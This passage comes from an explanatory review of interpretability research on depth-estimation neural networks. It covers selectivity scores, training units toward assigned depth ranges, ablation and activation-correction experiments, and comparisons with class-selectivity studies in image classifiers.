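Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, used fits of this kind on networks trained to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse visual cortex. They showed the networks striped patterns with eight different stripe spacings and fitted each unit's responses with the difference of two bell curves. They accepted a fit if it explained at least 10% of the variation. They describe their thresholds as loose, and this one is very weak because the curve has seven adjustable parameters and only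 eight points to fit. A good fit would mean much more with 64 depth bins and four parameters.

For orientation, Lima and colleagues used a score that depends on the order of the angles. They first subtracted each unit's lowest average from its whole curve, which removes any constant offset and leaves no negative values. They then treated the response at each angle as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the angle, since stripes look the same after a turn of 180°. The score is the length of the arrows' sum divided by the total of their lengths. Responses at neighbouring angles add up, while two equal responses 90° apart cancel and give a score of 0.

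For depth, which isn't circular, a similar measure could be the spread of the curve around its centre. This is the standard deviation of bin position, with each bin weighted by its average response minus the lowest average. The bell curve from the table has a spread of 2 bins, with or without the added constant. Two equal single-bin peaks 32 bins apart have a spread of 16 bins.

However, subtracting the minimum can make the score misleading when a curve is nearly flat. A curve that varies only between 1.00 and 1.01 becomes one that varies between 0 and 0.01, and its shape may be mostly noise. Anyone reporting the score should therefore also report the size of the variation.

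### Analysis of variance and mutual information

The scores so far need only the bin averages. Analysis of variance also uses the spread of activations within each bin. It splits the variation in a unit's activation across all pixels into variation between bins and variation within them, and the share between bins can serve as a score.

Two units can both average 1 in a bin if one has an activation of 1 at every pixel and the other has 10 at a tenth of the pixels and 0 at the rest. If both units are silent in the other 63 bins and all bins hold equally many pixels, both have a depth selectivity of 1, but the share of variance between bins is 100% for the first unit and about 10% for the second. Statistical significance is less useful here, because with millions of pixels even tiny differences between bins will pass a standard test.

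Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces our uncertainty about the depth bin. If all 64 bins hold equally many pixels, identifying the bin takes 6 bits. Suppose again that activations match the bin averages exactly. The straight ramp then provides all 6 bits, while a unit that is on for half the range provides 1 bit. A unit that responds in only one bin provides about 0.12 bits, because it is inactive for 63 out of 64 pixels, and inactivity rules out only one bin. Depth selectivity ranks the ramp and the single-bin unit in the opposite order, giving the ramp 1/3 and the single-bin unit the maximum score of 1.

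Morcos and colleagues found a similar mismatch between scores in trained image classifiers. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, lowered the units' class selectivity but raised their mutual information with the class. Scores can also differ in how they rank individual units. Gale and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 across AlexNet units between class selectivity and maximum informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate at the best threshold.

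Like depth selectivity, mutual information doesn't depend on the order of the bins, and it doesn't show which depths a unit responds to. It is also harder to estimate. The usual method sorts activations into intervals as well as depths into bins, and the estimate tends to be too high when some combinations contain few pixels.

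## Training each unit to respond to an assigned range

Most units in the ordinarily trained networks had low depth selectivity, so You and colleagues tried to raise it through training. Training gradually adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures only how wrong the predicted depths are. A second term in the loss can reward selectivity, because small changes to the weights cause small, computable changes in a unit's selectivity score.

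### Rewarding selectivity directly

The simplest version of this term is the units' average selectivity with a minus sign in front:

L_reg = −λ Σ_l (1/K_l) Σ_k DS_l,k

DS_l,k is the depth selectivity of unit k in layer l, K_l is the number of units in that layer, and λ weights selectivity relative to accuracy. Higher selectivity makes the term more negative, so reducing the loss raises selectivity.

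Each training step computes the bin averages from a small batch of images, so the depth at which it strengthens a unit's response can change from one step to the next. Hu and colleagues trained their network on eight images at a time, and You et al. kept the original training scheme. Suppose a unit responds most strongly at 8 m, but the next eight photographs show small bedrooms where nothing is farther away than 5 m. The unit's largest average in this batch might be at 3 m, so the training step strengthens its response at 3 m and weakens it elsewhere. The next step might strengthen its response at 2 m instead. Early in training, the strengthened depth can change even when a batch covers every depth, because the units don't have clear preferences yet.

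You et al. plotted the response curves of networks trained this way and found that some units had become selective, but many had not, and others no longer responded to any depth. You et al. attribute both failures to each unit's preferred bin changing during training.

The formula suggests how this could silence a unit. As the bell-curve example showed, adding a constant to a response curve lowers its score, so subtracting a constant raises it. Every batch therefore pushes the unit's overall activity down, while the increases at particular depths tend to cancel out if the preferred bin keeps changing. A unit whose activations have all fallen to zero usually can't recover, because small changes to its weights leave its output at zero and the training algorithm has no gradient to follow.

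### Choosing the bin in advance

To keep the target from moving, You and colleagues gave each unit a fixed bin before training began. Their assignment loss is

L_assign = −λ Σ_l (1/K_l) Σ_k (R_own − R_other) / (R_own + R_other)

R_own is the size of the unit's average response in its assigned bin, and R_other is the mean size of its responses in all the other bins. This score differs from the direct loss only in using the assigned bin instead of the bin with the largest average. It can therefore be negative, and a unit that responds everywhere except in its own bin gets −1.

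With N_b bins, the rule for assigning unit k to bin d_k is

d_k = ⌊k / (K_l / N_b)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Units and bins are both numbered from 0, and bin 0 is the nearest depth. In a layer with 64 units and 64 bins, K_l / N_b is 1, so unit k gets bin k. Layers D and MFF have these sizes, so each covers the whole range once. In a layer with 128 units, K_l / N_b is 2, so units 0 and 1 share bin 0, units 2 and 3 share bin 1, and so on up to units 126 and 127, which share bin 63.

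If a layer has fewer than 64 units, the number of bins drops to the number of units, so that every bin has a unit. This must apply to two layers in Lee's network, iconv1 and upconv1, which together have only 64 units. Each of their units is therefore assigned a wider range.

If a unit's bin is absent from a batch, the loss for that batch leaves out the unit. Treating the missing average as zero would not help the unit learn from the many other depths in the batch, at which it should be inactive, because the score would then be (0 − R_other)/(0 + R_other), which is −1 however the unit responds. Units assigned to the largest depths probably get fewer useful training steps under this rule, because few indoor photographs contain such depths.

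You et al. set λ to 0.1, so the term can raise or lower the loss by at most 0.1 for each layer. Because they report no other values of λ, their results don't show how selective a network could become before its accuracy suffered.

### One unit in one batch

Take unit 20 of layer D, and suppose that the 64 space-increasing bins cover 1 to 10 m. The unit's assigned range is then about 2.05 to 2.13 m. A batch of eight images, with depth maps of 152 by 114 pixels, has 138,624 pixels. The following activations are invented:

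1. In this batch, 2,000 pixels have a true depth in the unit's range. The unit's activations there add up to 1,200, so R_own is 0.6.
2. The batch also contains pixels from 50 other bins. The unit's averages in those bins have a mean of 0.4, so R_other is 0.4. The highest of them, 0.9, is in a bin near 5 m.
3. The unit's score is (0.6 − 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4), or 0.2. Multiplying by −0.1 and dividing by 64 units gives its contribution to the loss, about −0.0003.
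4. Raising R_own by 0.01 would increase the score by about 0.008, and lowering R_other by 0.01 would increase it by about 0.012. The training step therefore changes the weights so as to strengthen the response at 2.05 to 2.13 m and weaken it at other depths, including 5 m.

The direct loss would have the opposite effect on this unit. The unit's largest average response is near 5 m, so its score would already be 0.39, and training would strengthen its response there and weaken it at 2 m.

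The selectivity term favours these changes, but the actual step also depends on the error in the predicted depths, and reducing that error may require different changes. If the next batch has no pixels between 2.05 and 2.13 m, only that error affects the unit.

### What happened to selectivity and accuracy

The assignment loss raised selectivity in every layer that You and colleagues tried. The table gives their results for test images. For each row, they trained a network with the loss applied to the layers named in that row. "Before" refers to the ordinarily trained network.

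| Network and dataset | Layer | Selectivity before | Selectivity after | δ1.25 before | δ1.25 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, ResNet-50, NYU Depth V2 | D and MFF | 0.4286 | 0.7529 | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| | First refining layer | 0.4531 | 0.6846 | 0.849 | 0.860 |
| | Second refining layer | 0.4399 | 0.6701 | 0.849 | 0.862 |
| Hu, SENet-154, NYU Depth V2 | D and MFF | 0.4691 | 0.7693 | 0.874 | 0.882 |
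| | First refining layer | 0.5068 | 0.6945 | 0.874 | 0.881 |
| | Second refining layer | 0.4095 | 0.6626 | 0.874 | 0.883 |
| Lee, NYU Depth V2 | upconv3 | 0.4390 | 0.7434 | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| | upconv2 | 0.4262 | 0.7929 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| | upconv1 | 0.5507 | 0.8072 | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| | iconv1 | 0.3799 | 0.7667 | 0.885 | 0.882 |
| Lee, KITTI | upconv3 | 0.4795 | 0.7893 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| | upconv2 | 0.4181 | 0.8616 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
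| | upconv1 | 0.5988 | 0.8658 | 0.963 | 0.959 |
| | iconv1 | 0.4319 | 0.8000 | 0.963 | 0.961 |

Assigning bins mainly improved selectivity. For layers D and MFF, the direct loss gave a test selectivity of only 0.6039 with ResNet-50 and 0.5694 with SENet-154. Its δ1.25 scores, 0.857 and 0.881 respectively, were nearly as good as those with the assignment loss.

With 64 bins, a unit would score 0.75 if it were equally active in ten of them and silent in the rest, which is far from responding in a single bin. If the bins cover 1 to 10 m, ten of them span, for example, 3 m to about 4.3 m. The units may be unable to respond to a much narrower range, because the network itself can't determine from the image which bin a surface is in.

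The results for CSPN, which receives some measured depths along with the image, support this explanation. Its selectivity rose from 0.4022 to 0.9394 on training images and from 0.4213 to 0.9475 on test images. If CSPN's units also had 64 bins, a score of 0.9475 would correspond to a unit equally active in about three of them. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.02 of the true depth rose from 0.832 to 0.860, δ1.25 stayed at 0.992, and the RMS error rose from 0.117 to 0.119 m.

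A unit can also have high depth selectivity when it peaks in a bin other than the one it was assigned. You et al. don't report how many units peak in their assigned bins, but readers can check the curves in their supplement.

### Are the accuracy changes real?

The changes in δ1.25 are small, a rise of 0.007 to 0.013 in Hu's network and a fall of 0.002 to 0.005 in Lee's. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights will generally differ a little in accuracy. You et al. report neither repeated runs nor error bars, so we don't know how large that difference is in this case.

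The changes within each network are in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the three ResNet-50 rows share a single baseline of 0.849. If the baseline network happened to turn out slightly worse than usual, all three trained versions would look like improvements.

Hu and colleagues originally published a δ1.25 of 0.843 for the ResNet-50 version and 0.866 for the SENet-154 version. The baselines in the table are higher by 0.006 and 0.008, about as much as the SENet-154 version gained from the assignment loss. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the measures were calculated rather than from chance, because the RMS error for ResNet-50 differs much more, at 0.555 m in the original publication and 0.443 m in the table.

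The baseline for Lee's network on NYU Depth V2 has a different problem. Its accuracy figures match, to three decimals, the ones that Lee and colleagues published, as listed in *AdaBins* (Bhat, Alhashim and Wonka, 2020). A newly trained network would be unlikely to match them so exactly, so You et al. may have compared their own training runs with a network that someone else had trained. In that case, the small loss of accuracy could come from any difference between the two setups.

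My reading of "no harm to accuracy" would be that any harm is too small to detect with one run per setting.

The assignment loss could also make object boundaries in the predicted depth maps less accurate, because it gives every unit in layers D and MFF a depth range and so penalizes units that mark edges at all distances. Hu and colleagues argue that δ1.25 and RMS error are poor at detecting distorted or blurry boundaries, and they propose separate scores for how well the edges in the predicted depth map match the true edges. You et al. show a few predicted depth maps side by side but report no edge scores.

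### Networks with depth bins in their output

The assignment loss in effect trains a hidden layer to sort pixels into depth bins. Other networks do this explicitly in their last layer. DORN, a 2018 network from Fu and colleagues, predicts which of a fixed series of depth intervals each pixel belongs to. Bhat and colleagues point out that choosing one bin per pixel produces visible steps in the depth map, where the predicted depth of a smooth wall or floor jumps from one bin to the next.

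Their own network, AdaBins, avoids the steps by taking a weighted sum. It predicts a depth as follows:

1. For each image, a small transformer module outputs N bin widths b_1 to b_N, scaled so that they add up to 1.
2. The widths determine the bin centres. With depths from d_min to d_max, the centre of bin i is c_i = d_min + (d_max − d_min)(b_i/2 + b_1 + … + b_(i−1)).
3. For each pixel, the network outputs N positive numbers p_1 to p_N that add up to 1, which Bhat et al. interpret as the probabilities of the bins.
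4. The predicted depth is Σ_k c_k p_k.

For example, a range of 0 to 10 m can be divided into three bins whose widths are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 of the range. The bins run from 0 to 2 m, 2 to 5 m and 5 to 10 m, with centres at 1, 3.5 and 7.5 m. If a pixel has probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for these bins, its predicted depth is 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 7.5, or 4.05 m. Choosing the most likely bin would give 3.5 m. When the probabilities change gradually across a surface, so does the weighted sum.

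The sum can also give a depth inside a bin with zero probability. If the nearest and farthest bins each have a probability of 0.5, the predicted depth is 4.25 m, which is in the middle bin. So even in this kind of network, you can't always infer the final depth from the label of an active channel.

Still, each channel's role is much clearer than a hidden unit's. Each channel's probability is multiplied by one known depth, and the results are added up. In the networks that You et al. trained, later layers can combine the units in more complicated ways, and the loss does not constrain how.

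Bhat and colleagues' network was more accurate on NYU Depth V2 when it used bins. Its δ1.25 was 0.881 when it predicted depth directly, 0.896 with fixed bins that widened with distance, and 0.903 with bins that varied between images. The comparison between direct prediction and fixed bins doesn't isolate the effect of the bins, because the direct version also lacked the added module, which has 5.8 million parameters.

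The gain from 0.896 to 0.903 comes with channels that are harder to label. A unit trained with the assignment loss has the same target range in every image, but in AdaBins, channel 100 of 256 may cover a range near 1 m in a close-up of furniture and near 4 m in a picture of a corridor. *LocalBins* (2022) estimates a separate set of bins at every pixel, so its channels have no fixed range even within one image.

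### Selectivity and accuracy in image classifiers

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that making units more selective may have drawbacks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a class-selectivity term to the loss of three convolutional networks. The term has nearly the same form as the direct loss for depth, with a weight α in place of λ. A positive α raises class selectivity and a negative one lowers it. They trained 20 networks for each setting, from different random starts, to separate real effects from chance.

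Raising selectivity reduced accuracy. In a ResNet18 trained to sort the small photographs in the Tiny ImageNet dataset into 200 classes, accuracy fell significantly even at 0.1, the smallest positive weight on the selectivity term tested. Accuracy was about 52% without the term and about 25% at a weight of 5.

Lowering class selectivity often did not reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it. At α = −1, ResNet18's average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. ResNet20, a smaller network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10, lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

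Leavitt and Morcos also ruled out two other explanations for their results. A network trained with the negative term could have spread its selectivity across combinations of units, which the score for single units would not measure. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too. Raising selectivity could also have lowered accuracy simply by making units stop responding. Many units in ResNet20 did stop responding altogether, so Leavitt and Morcos repeated the training with an activation function that passes on a weak signal when its input is below zero. All the units kept responding, but accuracy still fell.

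The dead units are also evidence about why the direct loss failed for depth. The classifiers used batches of 4,096 images for 200 classes and 256 images for ten classes, so an average batch contained at least 20 images of each class, and a class was almost never missing. ResNet20's units still died, so absent depth bins can't be the only way this kind of loss silences units. This fits the point that lowering a unit's activity everywhere raises its score.

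### Why depth might be different

Leavitt and Morcos also tried raising class selectivity in only the last three layers before the output, and accuracy dropped immediately in both networks they tested. You et al. trained only layers near the output, where selectivity might be expected to do less harm because the network must soon produce an answer.

The fixed assignment may also contribute to the difference, but it can't explain much of it, because the direct loss didn't reduce the accuracy of Hu's network either. The assignment guarantees that every depth has a unit responsible for it, whereas under the direct loss many units could come to respond to the same class and leave other classes without a unit.

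I find the order of depths the more convincing explanation, though nobody has tested it directly. A classifier can use one unit for fur and combine it with others to recognize dogs, cats and bears. Raising class selectivity discourages such units because they respond to several classes. Raising depth selectivity discourages units from responding to distant depths, but they can still respond to neighbouring ones. A unit that scores 0.75 may be active over about ten bins, so several units can respond to the same pixel, and their relative activations can indicate its depth more finely than a single bin would.

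It is also possible that depth isn't different. Lee's network lost a little accuracy in all eight comparisons, and the weight of 0.1 may have been too small to reduce accuracy much. The same number had a clear effect in ResNet18, but the weights aren't comparable because the rest of the loss is on a different scale. Training depth networks with a series of positive and negative weights, and several random starts for each, would settle the question. The negative weights would show whether a depth network can work without range-selective units.

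### Imposed and spontaneous selectivity

One objection to the assignment loss is that it creates the property it was supposed to reveal. If training rewards unit 20 for responding at 2.1 m, finding that it does so shows only that the training worked, not how an ordinary network represents depth. The evidence on that still comes from the response curves and modest scores obtained before the intervention.

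High selectivity scores are also less informative when units are trained to achieve them, because a unit can reach a high score in unhelpful ways, such as by responding only to a handful of pixels in its bin. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with a second measure of selectivity and by counting how many images activated each unit. You et al. report no second measure, though their activation maps show some units active across large areas at the assigned depth.

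They defend the method by citing the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that people should build models they can interpret instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, since such explanations may leave out much of what the model does. On this view, a network whose units have known ranges is useful even if the ranges are imposed, so the case for the method doesn't depend on what ordinary networks do. The method also needs no change to the architecture and no labels beyond the depth maps already used for training. I think this defence is reasonable, but it makes the accuracy claims more important, because anyone who wants the interpretable units has to use the modified network instead of the original.

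You et al. give one example of how such a network could help explain mistakes. They altered input images with a standard attack that changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, which lowered δ1.25 from 0.843 to 0.488. In the image they show, the network placed many of the pixels it got wrong in the 11th depth bin, and Unit 11 of layer MFF was active in the same region.

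This locates the error in a particular unit, which would be hard to do in the original network. But the predicted depth map already showed that the network had placed those pixels at the wrong distance, and the activation map doesn't show why the altered pixels activated Unit 11. The overlap also doesn't prove that the unit caused the error, since a unit can be active where the error occurs and still have little influence on later layers.

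## Testing whether selective units drive the prediction

A response curve shows how a unit's activations correlate with the true depth, and its formula doesn't use the predicted depth. A unit could therefore have a sharp peak at 3 m but little or no influence on the output, for example because the next layer multiplies its activation by weights close to zero. To test whether the unit's activity affects the prediction, researchers have to change that activity, leave the rest of the network alone and compare the outputs.

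Even a unit that affects the output may not be supplying the depth. Suppose a unit responds to tabletops, which in indoor photographs are often about 2 m away. Its response would peak at 2 m, but later layers might use it only to locate the boundaries between surfaces, and take the distance from other units. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) points out that the same doubt applies to depth that a probe (a small model trained on a network's activations) can read from a layer.

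Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses number as an example. Recordings showed that some neurons in the monkey parietal cortex fire differently depending on how many items the animal sees. The evidence that the animal uses these neurons came from silencing such neurons with drugs, after which the monkeys stopped responding to number.

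### Removing units in order of selectivity

You and colleagues first tried ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero. They ranked the 128 units of layers D and MFF in Hu's ordinarily trained network by depth selectivity, then removed them one after another, starting with the most selective, and tracked the accuracy of the predictions. In a second run, they started with the least selective. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the most selective units first, and they concluded that more depth-selective units are more important.

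Removing units cumulatively makes sense because networks usually have more units than they need. Removing one unit often makes almost no difference, but removing several together can reduce performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) chose cumulative removal for this reason in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*.

The result is better evidence than a response curve because it comes from changing the network. But it concerns groups of units, and something other than selectivity could explain why one group matters more.

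The layer a unit belongs to could explain why accuracy falls faster when the most selective units are removed first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that MFF units have selectivity scores of about 0.5 and removing each one lowers accuracy by 2 points, while D units score about 0.35 and removing each one lowers accuracy by half a point. Suppose also that selectivity makes no difference within either layer. Ranking all the units together by selectivity still puts the MFF units first, so accuracy falls faster in that order. The published selectivity score is a single average over both layers, so it doesn't show whether they differ in selectivity.

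Amjad and colleagues found this kind of distortion in practice, though in the opposite direction. They trained small image classifiers, 50 for each setting on the simpler datasets, and ranked the units by a class-selectivity score of their own. Selectivity was a poor guide to which units mattered when they ranked all the layers together, but within each layer the more selective units did matter more, at least in networks whose units set negative values to zero. Ranking the layers together hid this relationship because the scores differed so much between layers, and Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing scores across layers. Repeating the depth experiment separately for D and MFF would remove the problem.

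Activation size is another possible explanation. Depth selectivity depends only on the ratio of a unit's averages, so a unit with activations around 10 and one with activations around 0.1 can have the same score. Setting the first unit to zero changes the next layer's input much more. If the selective units had larger activations, removing them would do more damage regardless of what they responded to.

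Response size could also work against the result. A unit with a large constant in its response gets a low score, and setting it to zero removes the constant along with the variation, which disturbs later layers at every pixel. Replacing the activation with the unit's mean would remove only the variation. Morcos and colleagues found that this did significantly more damage than zeroing in their image classifiers, whereas Amjad and colleagues saw slightly less damage in a few cases. The depth experiment would be worth running both ways.

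Removing units in several random orders would show how fast accuracy falls when the ranking is arbitrary. Removing them in order of average activation would directly test whether activation size explains the drop. If accuracy fell just as fast in that order, selectivity would add little to the explanation.

Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation can show that a trained network relies on selective units, but not that it had to develop them to be accurate. Testing that requires discouraging selectivity during training, which they did for classifiers but nobody seems to have done for depth.

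### Class selectivity and importance in classifiers

Morcos and colleagues had already tested whether more selective units matter more in image classifiers, and mostly found that they don't. They removed units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity with the resulting change in the loss on test images. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, but noted that they had tested selectivity only for classes.

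Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. Their best-known example is a unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

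For over half of the units in the same layer as the bed unit, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on at least one class. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger drop on the worst-hit class, even though it lowered overall accuracy less, so the two groups' measurements are compatible.

When a unit is removed, the largest of the 365 per-class changes will be sizeable even if all the changes are noise. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of all the units in the layer, and compared the worst-hit classes. Removing individual units did more damage to particular classes. They also used each unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class its removal would hurt most. The prediction was right for 38% of units in networks they had not used to fit it. That is far above chance with 365 classes,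 but the class suggested by a unit's activity was still wrong for most units.

Overall depth accuracy is also insensitive to damage confined to one depth bin. If 64 bins held equal numbers of pixels and removing a unit ruined every prediction in its own bin, an overall δ1.25 of 0.849 would fall by only about 0.013. It is therefore a little surprising that the depth experiment found a relationship between selectivity and overall accuracy. Removing many units together probably made the effect easier to detect. Layers D and MFF also feed into the network at the same point, so the comparison is closer to the within-layer rankings, where class selectivity did predict importance.

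### Removing a unit tuned to 3 m

A sharper test of a depth label, modeled on the bed unit example, would remove a unit whose response curve peaks at, say, 3 m and check whether this harms predictions near 3 m more than predictions at other depths.

The test compares the network's average error in each depth bin before and after setting the unit to zero. The change in error across the bins forms a damage curve, which can be plotted beside the unit's response curve. Testing all 128 units takes 128 passes through the test images.

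If a unit is active only around 3 m, a damage curve that peaks there partly repeats what the response curve already showed. Setting the unit to zero on a wall at 6 m changes nothing there, because its output is already zero. Filters in later layers spread the unit's influence to nearby pixels, but removing it can do little damage anywhere else. The size of the damage and the direction in which the predictions move are more informative. The size is particularly useful when compared with the damage at 3 m from removing an equally active unit without a clear range.

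An even more demanding test is to activate the unit where it is normally silent. If raising its activation on the wall at 6 m pulls the predicted depth towards 3 m, later layers are using its activity as a sign of that distance, which the response curve alone cannot establish.

Neighbouring units could also mask the effect of removing a single unit. With 64 bins covering 1 to 10 m, about six bins lie between 2.7 and 3.3 m. In the specially trained network, layers D and MFF each have one unit per bin, so about a dozen units have assigned ranges in that interval. Removing one leaves all the others, so it would make sense to remove them together. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average, and when they removed ten, it fell by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

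No published study of depth networks appears to have run this test. The closest follow-up is by Xiong and colleagues, who worked on predicting the height of buildings and trees. They scored units for selectivity but intervened on the input, for example by pasting larger or smaller buildings into aerial images. One of their results suggests that removing single units might have little effect. On one dataset, a version of their network with 16 units in its last layer, instead of 512, had an average error only about 4% larger.

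The closest experiment on a numerical quantity is in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* (Mistry, Strock and colleagues, 2023). They trained a network, already pre-trained on object recognition, to report the number of dots in an image, from 1 to 9, and it reached 99.6% accuracy. Some units in the last of its four main layers preferred the same number before and after this training. Removing those units did not reduce accuracy, but removing all the other units in the layer reduced it considerably.

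A preference for one number therefore didn't make those units necessary. But the comparison is uneven, because only 3% to 14% of the units with an initial preference kept it, depending on how strict the definition of preference is. The accuracy figures also combine all nine numbers, so they don't show whether removing units that prefer five makes the network worse at recognizing five.

### Correcting the activations

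You and colleagues also devised an intervention of their own, partly because removing single units has so little effect. Instead of removing a unit's activity, they changed it to what the true depth would call for:

1. For each unit, take the response curve from the training images.
2. Shrink the true depth map of a test image to the size of the activation map, using the nearest depth value at each location instead of a blend.
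3. At every location, replace the unit's activation with its training average for the true depth there.
4. Let the remaining layers compute a new depth map.

In their example, a unit has an activation of 2.0 at a pixel whose true depth is in bin 50. The unit's training average for bin 50 is 2.4, so 2.4 replaces 2.0. They call this correction. It had opposite effects on the two kinds of network:

| Network | δ1.25 before | δ1.25 after | RMS error before (m) | RMS error after (m) |
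|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with assigned ranges | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.422 | 0.362 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.849 | 0.779 | 0.443 | 0.582 |
| SENet-154, trained with assigned ranges | 0.882 | 0.927 | 0.396 | 0.354 |
| SENet-154, ordinary training | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.409 | 0.466 |

In the paper's table, both baseline networks got worse on both measures. With ResNet-50, the share of pixels failing the δ1.25 test rose from 15.1% to 22.1%. The text nevertheless describes the improvement in the specially trained networks as larger than the "gain on baseline models".

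The correction uses the true depth that the network is supposed to predict, so the higher scores of the specially trained networks do not show a better way to estimate depth. You et al. acknowledge this. If they corrected all 128 units, as their description implies, the refining module's only input was the true depth, rewritten as the typical activations for each bin, not the photograph. In that case, a δ1.25 of 0.947 means that the module could turn those activations back into roughly the right depth at 94.7% of pixels.

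That is good evidence that activity in these layers affects the output in the way the response curves suggest. But it applies to the layers as a whole, and doesn't show that any particular unit is needed or that the units have to be range-selective. Monotonic units that followed depth closely could pass the same test, because their averages would also indicate the true depth. Correcting only the units assigned to ranges near 3 m would be a better test of individual labels.

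### Why correction made ordinary networks worse

It seems odd that supplying the true depth made predictions worse. If later layers only multiplied the activations at each pixel by fixed weights and added them up, the prediction from the average activations at 3 m would equal the average of all the predictions at 3 m. Correction would then cancel the scatter in the predictions, and accuracy should improve unless the average prediction was itself far from 3 m. The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that the refining module uses combinations of activations that are lost in averaging.

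An invented example has two units, P and Q, and two depths. At 3 m, P's activation is 2 and Q's is 0 at half of the pixels, and the values are swapped at the other half. At 5 m, both activations are 2 at half of the pixels and 0 at the other half. The depth can be determined from the two activations together, because exactly one unit is active only at 3 m. But each unit's average activation is 1 at both depths, so both response curves are flat. Correction would set both activations to 1 at every pixel, which would remove the difference between 3 m and 5 m.

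Ordinary units may carry a good deal of information that their response curves average away. Their activations at a given depth can also vary with edges, textures and the type of surface, and later layers can use that variation to sharpen the depth estimate. This fits the ordinary networks' modest selectivity scores, and it means that the curves are a poor summary of what the refining module uses.

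In the same example, however, no real pixel has activations of 1 and 1, so the later layers were never trained on that combination. Correction may have harmed the ordinary networks partly by giving their later layers unfamiliar inputs, even where the averages still distinguished one depth from another. Training with assigned ranges would reduce this problem, because a unit that responds consistently at its own depth has an average close to its usual activation.

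To separate the two causes, one could replace the activations at each pixel with all 128 from a real training pixel at the same depth. Each combination of activations would then be one that occurs in training, but everything specific to the scene except its depth would be lost. If accuracy recovered, the main cause would be that the averages were unlike real activations. Copying small patches instead of single pixels would also keep neighbouring activations compatible.

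### Tracing one error to one unit

The last test again uses the attack on the specially trained network. The network wrongly placed many pixels of an altered photograph in the 11th depth bin, and Unit 11 of layer MFF was active in the same region. You et al. present this activity as an explanation of the mistake.

Some overlap was to be expected, because Unit 11 will usually be active wherever the network predicts a depth in that bin, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The example confirms that the unit's label still fitted the network's output on an image designed to fool the network.

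Blaming the unit for the error also means claiming that the error would have been smaller if the unit had behaved differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls this a counterfactual query, a question about how the output would have changed under a different intervention, given what actually happened and with everything else held fixed. This one would be easy to answer by running the original photograph, saving Unit 11's activation map, and then running the altered photograph with the saved map in place of the new one. If most of the wrong pixels returned to their earlier depths, Unit 11 would be a major cause of the error. If few did, the attack must have worked largely through other units, and the change in Unit 11 would be one of its many side effects.

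A single image also can't show how often errors can be traced this way. One could check, for every wrongly predicted pixel in the NYU Depth V2 test set, whether the unit assigned to the predicted depth is among the most active. Ordinary mistakes would matter more than those caused by an attack, because an attack pushes activations in directions that natural photographs rarely do. The same check should be run on correctly predicted pixels. If the assigned unit is among the most active just as often there, its activity helps to show which depth the network predicted, but not whether the prediction is wrong.

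## What saliency maps and visual-cue experiments show

Unit 11 was active where the network made a mistake, but this doesn't show what in the photograph activated it. Two older lines of research start from the image. Researchers use saliency maps to look for the pixels that matter most to the prediction. In visual-cue experiments, they change one property of the image at a time, such as the size of a car, and measure how the predicted depth changes.

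### One saliency map per output

A saliency map shows how strongly each input pixel affects an output. For an image classifier, the simplest version measures how much the score for "dog" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. A single map is enough here because there is only one score to explain.

Explaining a depth network's output with saliency maps takes a separate map for each depth it predicts. Hu's network predicts 17,328 depths per photograph, which means 17,328 saliency maps, each with 69,312 values. A single map could explain the sum of the predicted depths, but opposite effects can cancel. If brightening a pixel raises the predicted depth at one location by 0.1 m and lowers it at another by 0.1 m, the sum stays the same and the pixel looks irrelevant. Even without cancellation, a bright spot on the combined map doesn't show which depths it affects. Zunzhi You and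 colleagues therefore consider highlighted pixels a poor way to explain a whole depth map.

### The fewest pixels that preserve the depth map

Instead of explaining each output, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a network still produces almost the same depth map. They trained a second network, G, to choose the pixels:

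1. G receives the image I and outputs a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel.
2. Multiplying the image by the mask fades out the pixels with low values.
3. The depth network N, whose weights stay fixed, predicts a depth map from the masked image.
4. Training changes G's weights to minimize the following quantity:

l_dif(Y, N(I ⊙ G(I))) + λ · (1/n) · ‖G(I)‖₁

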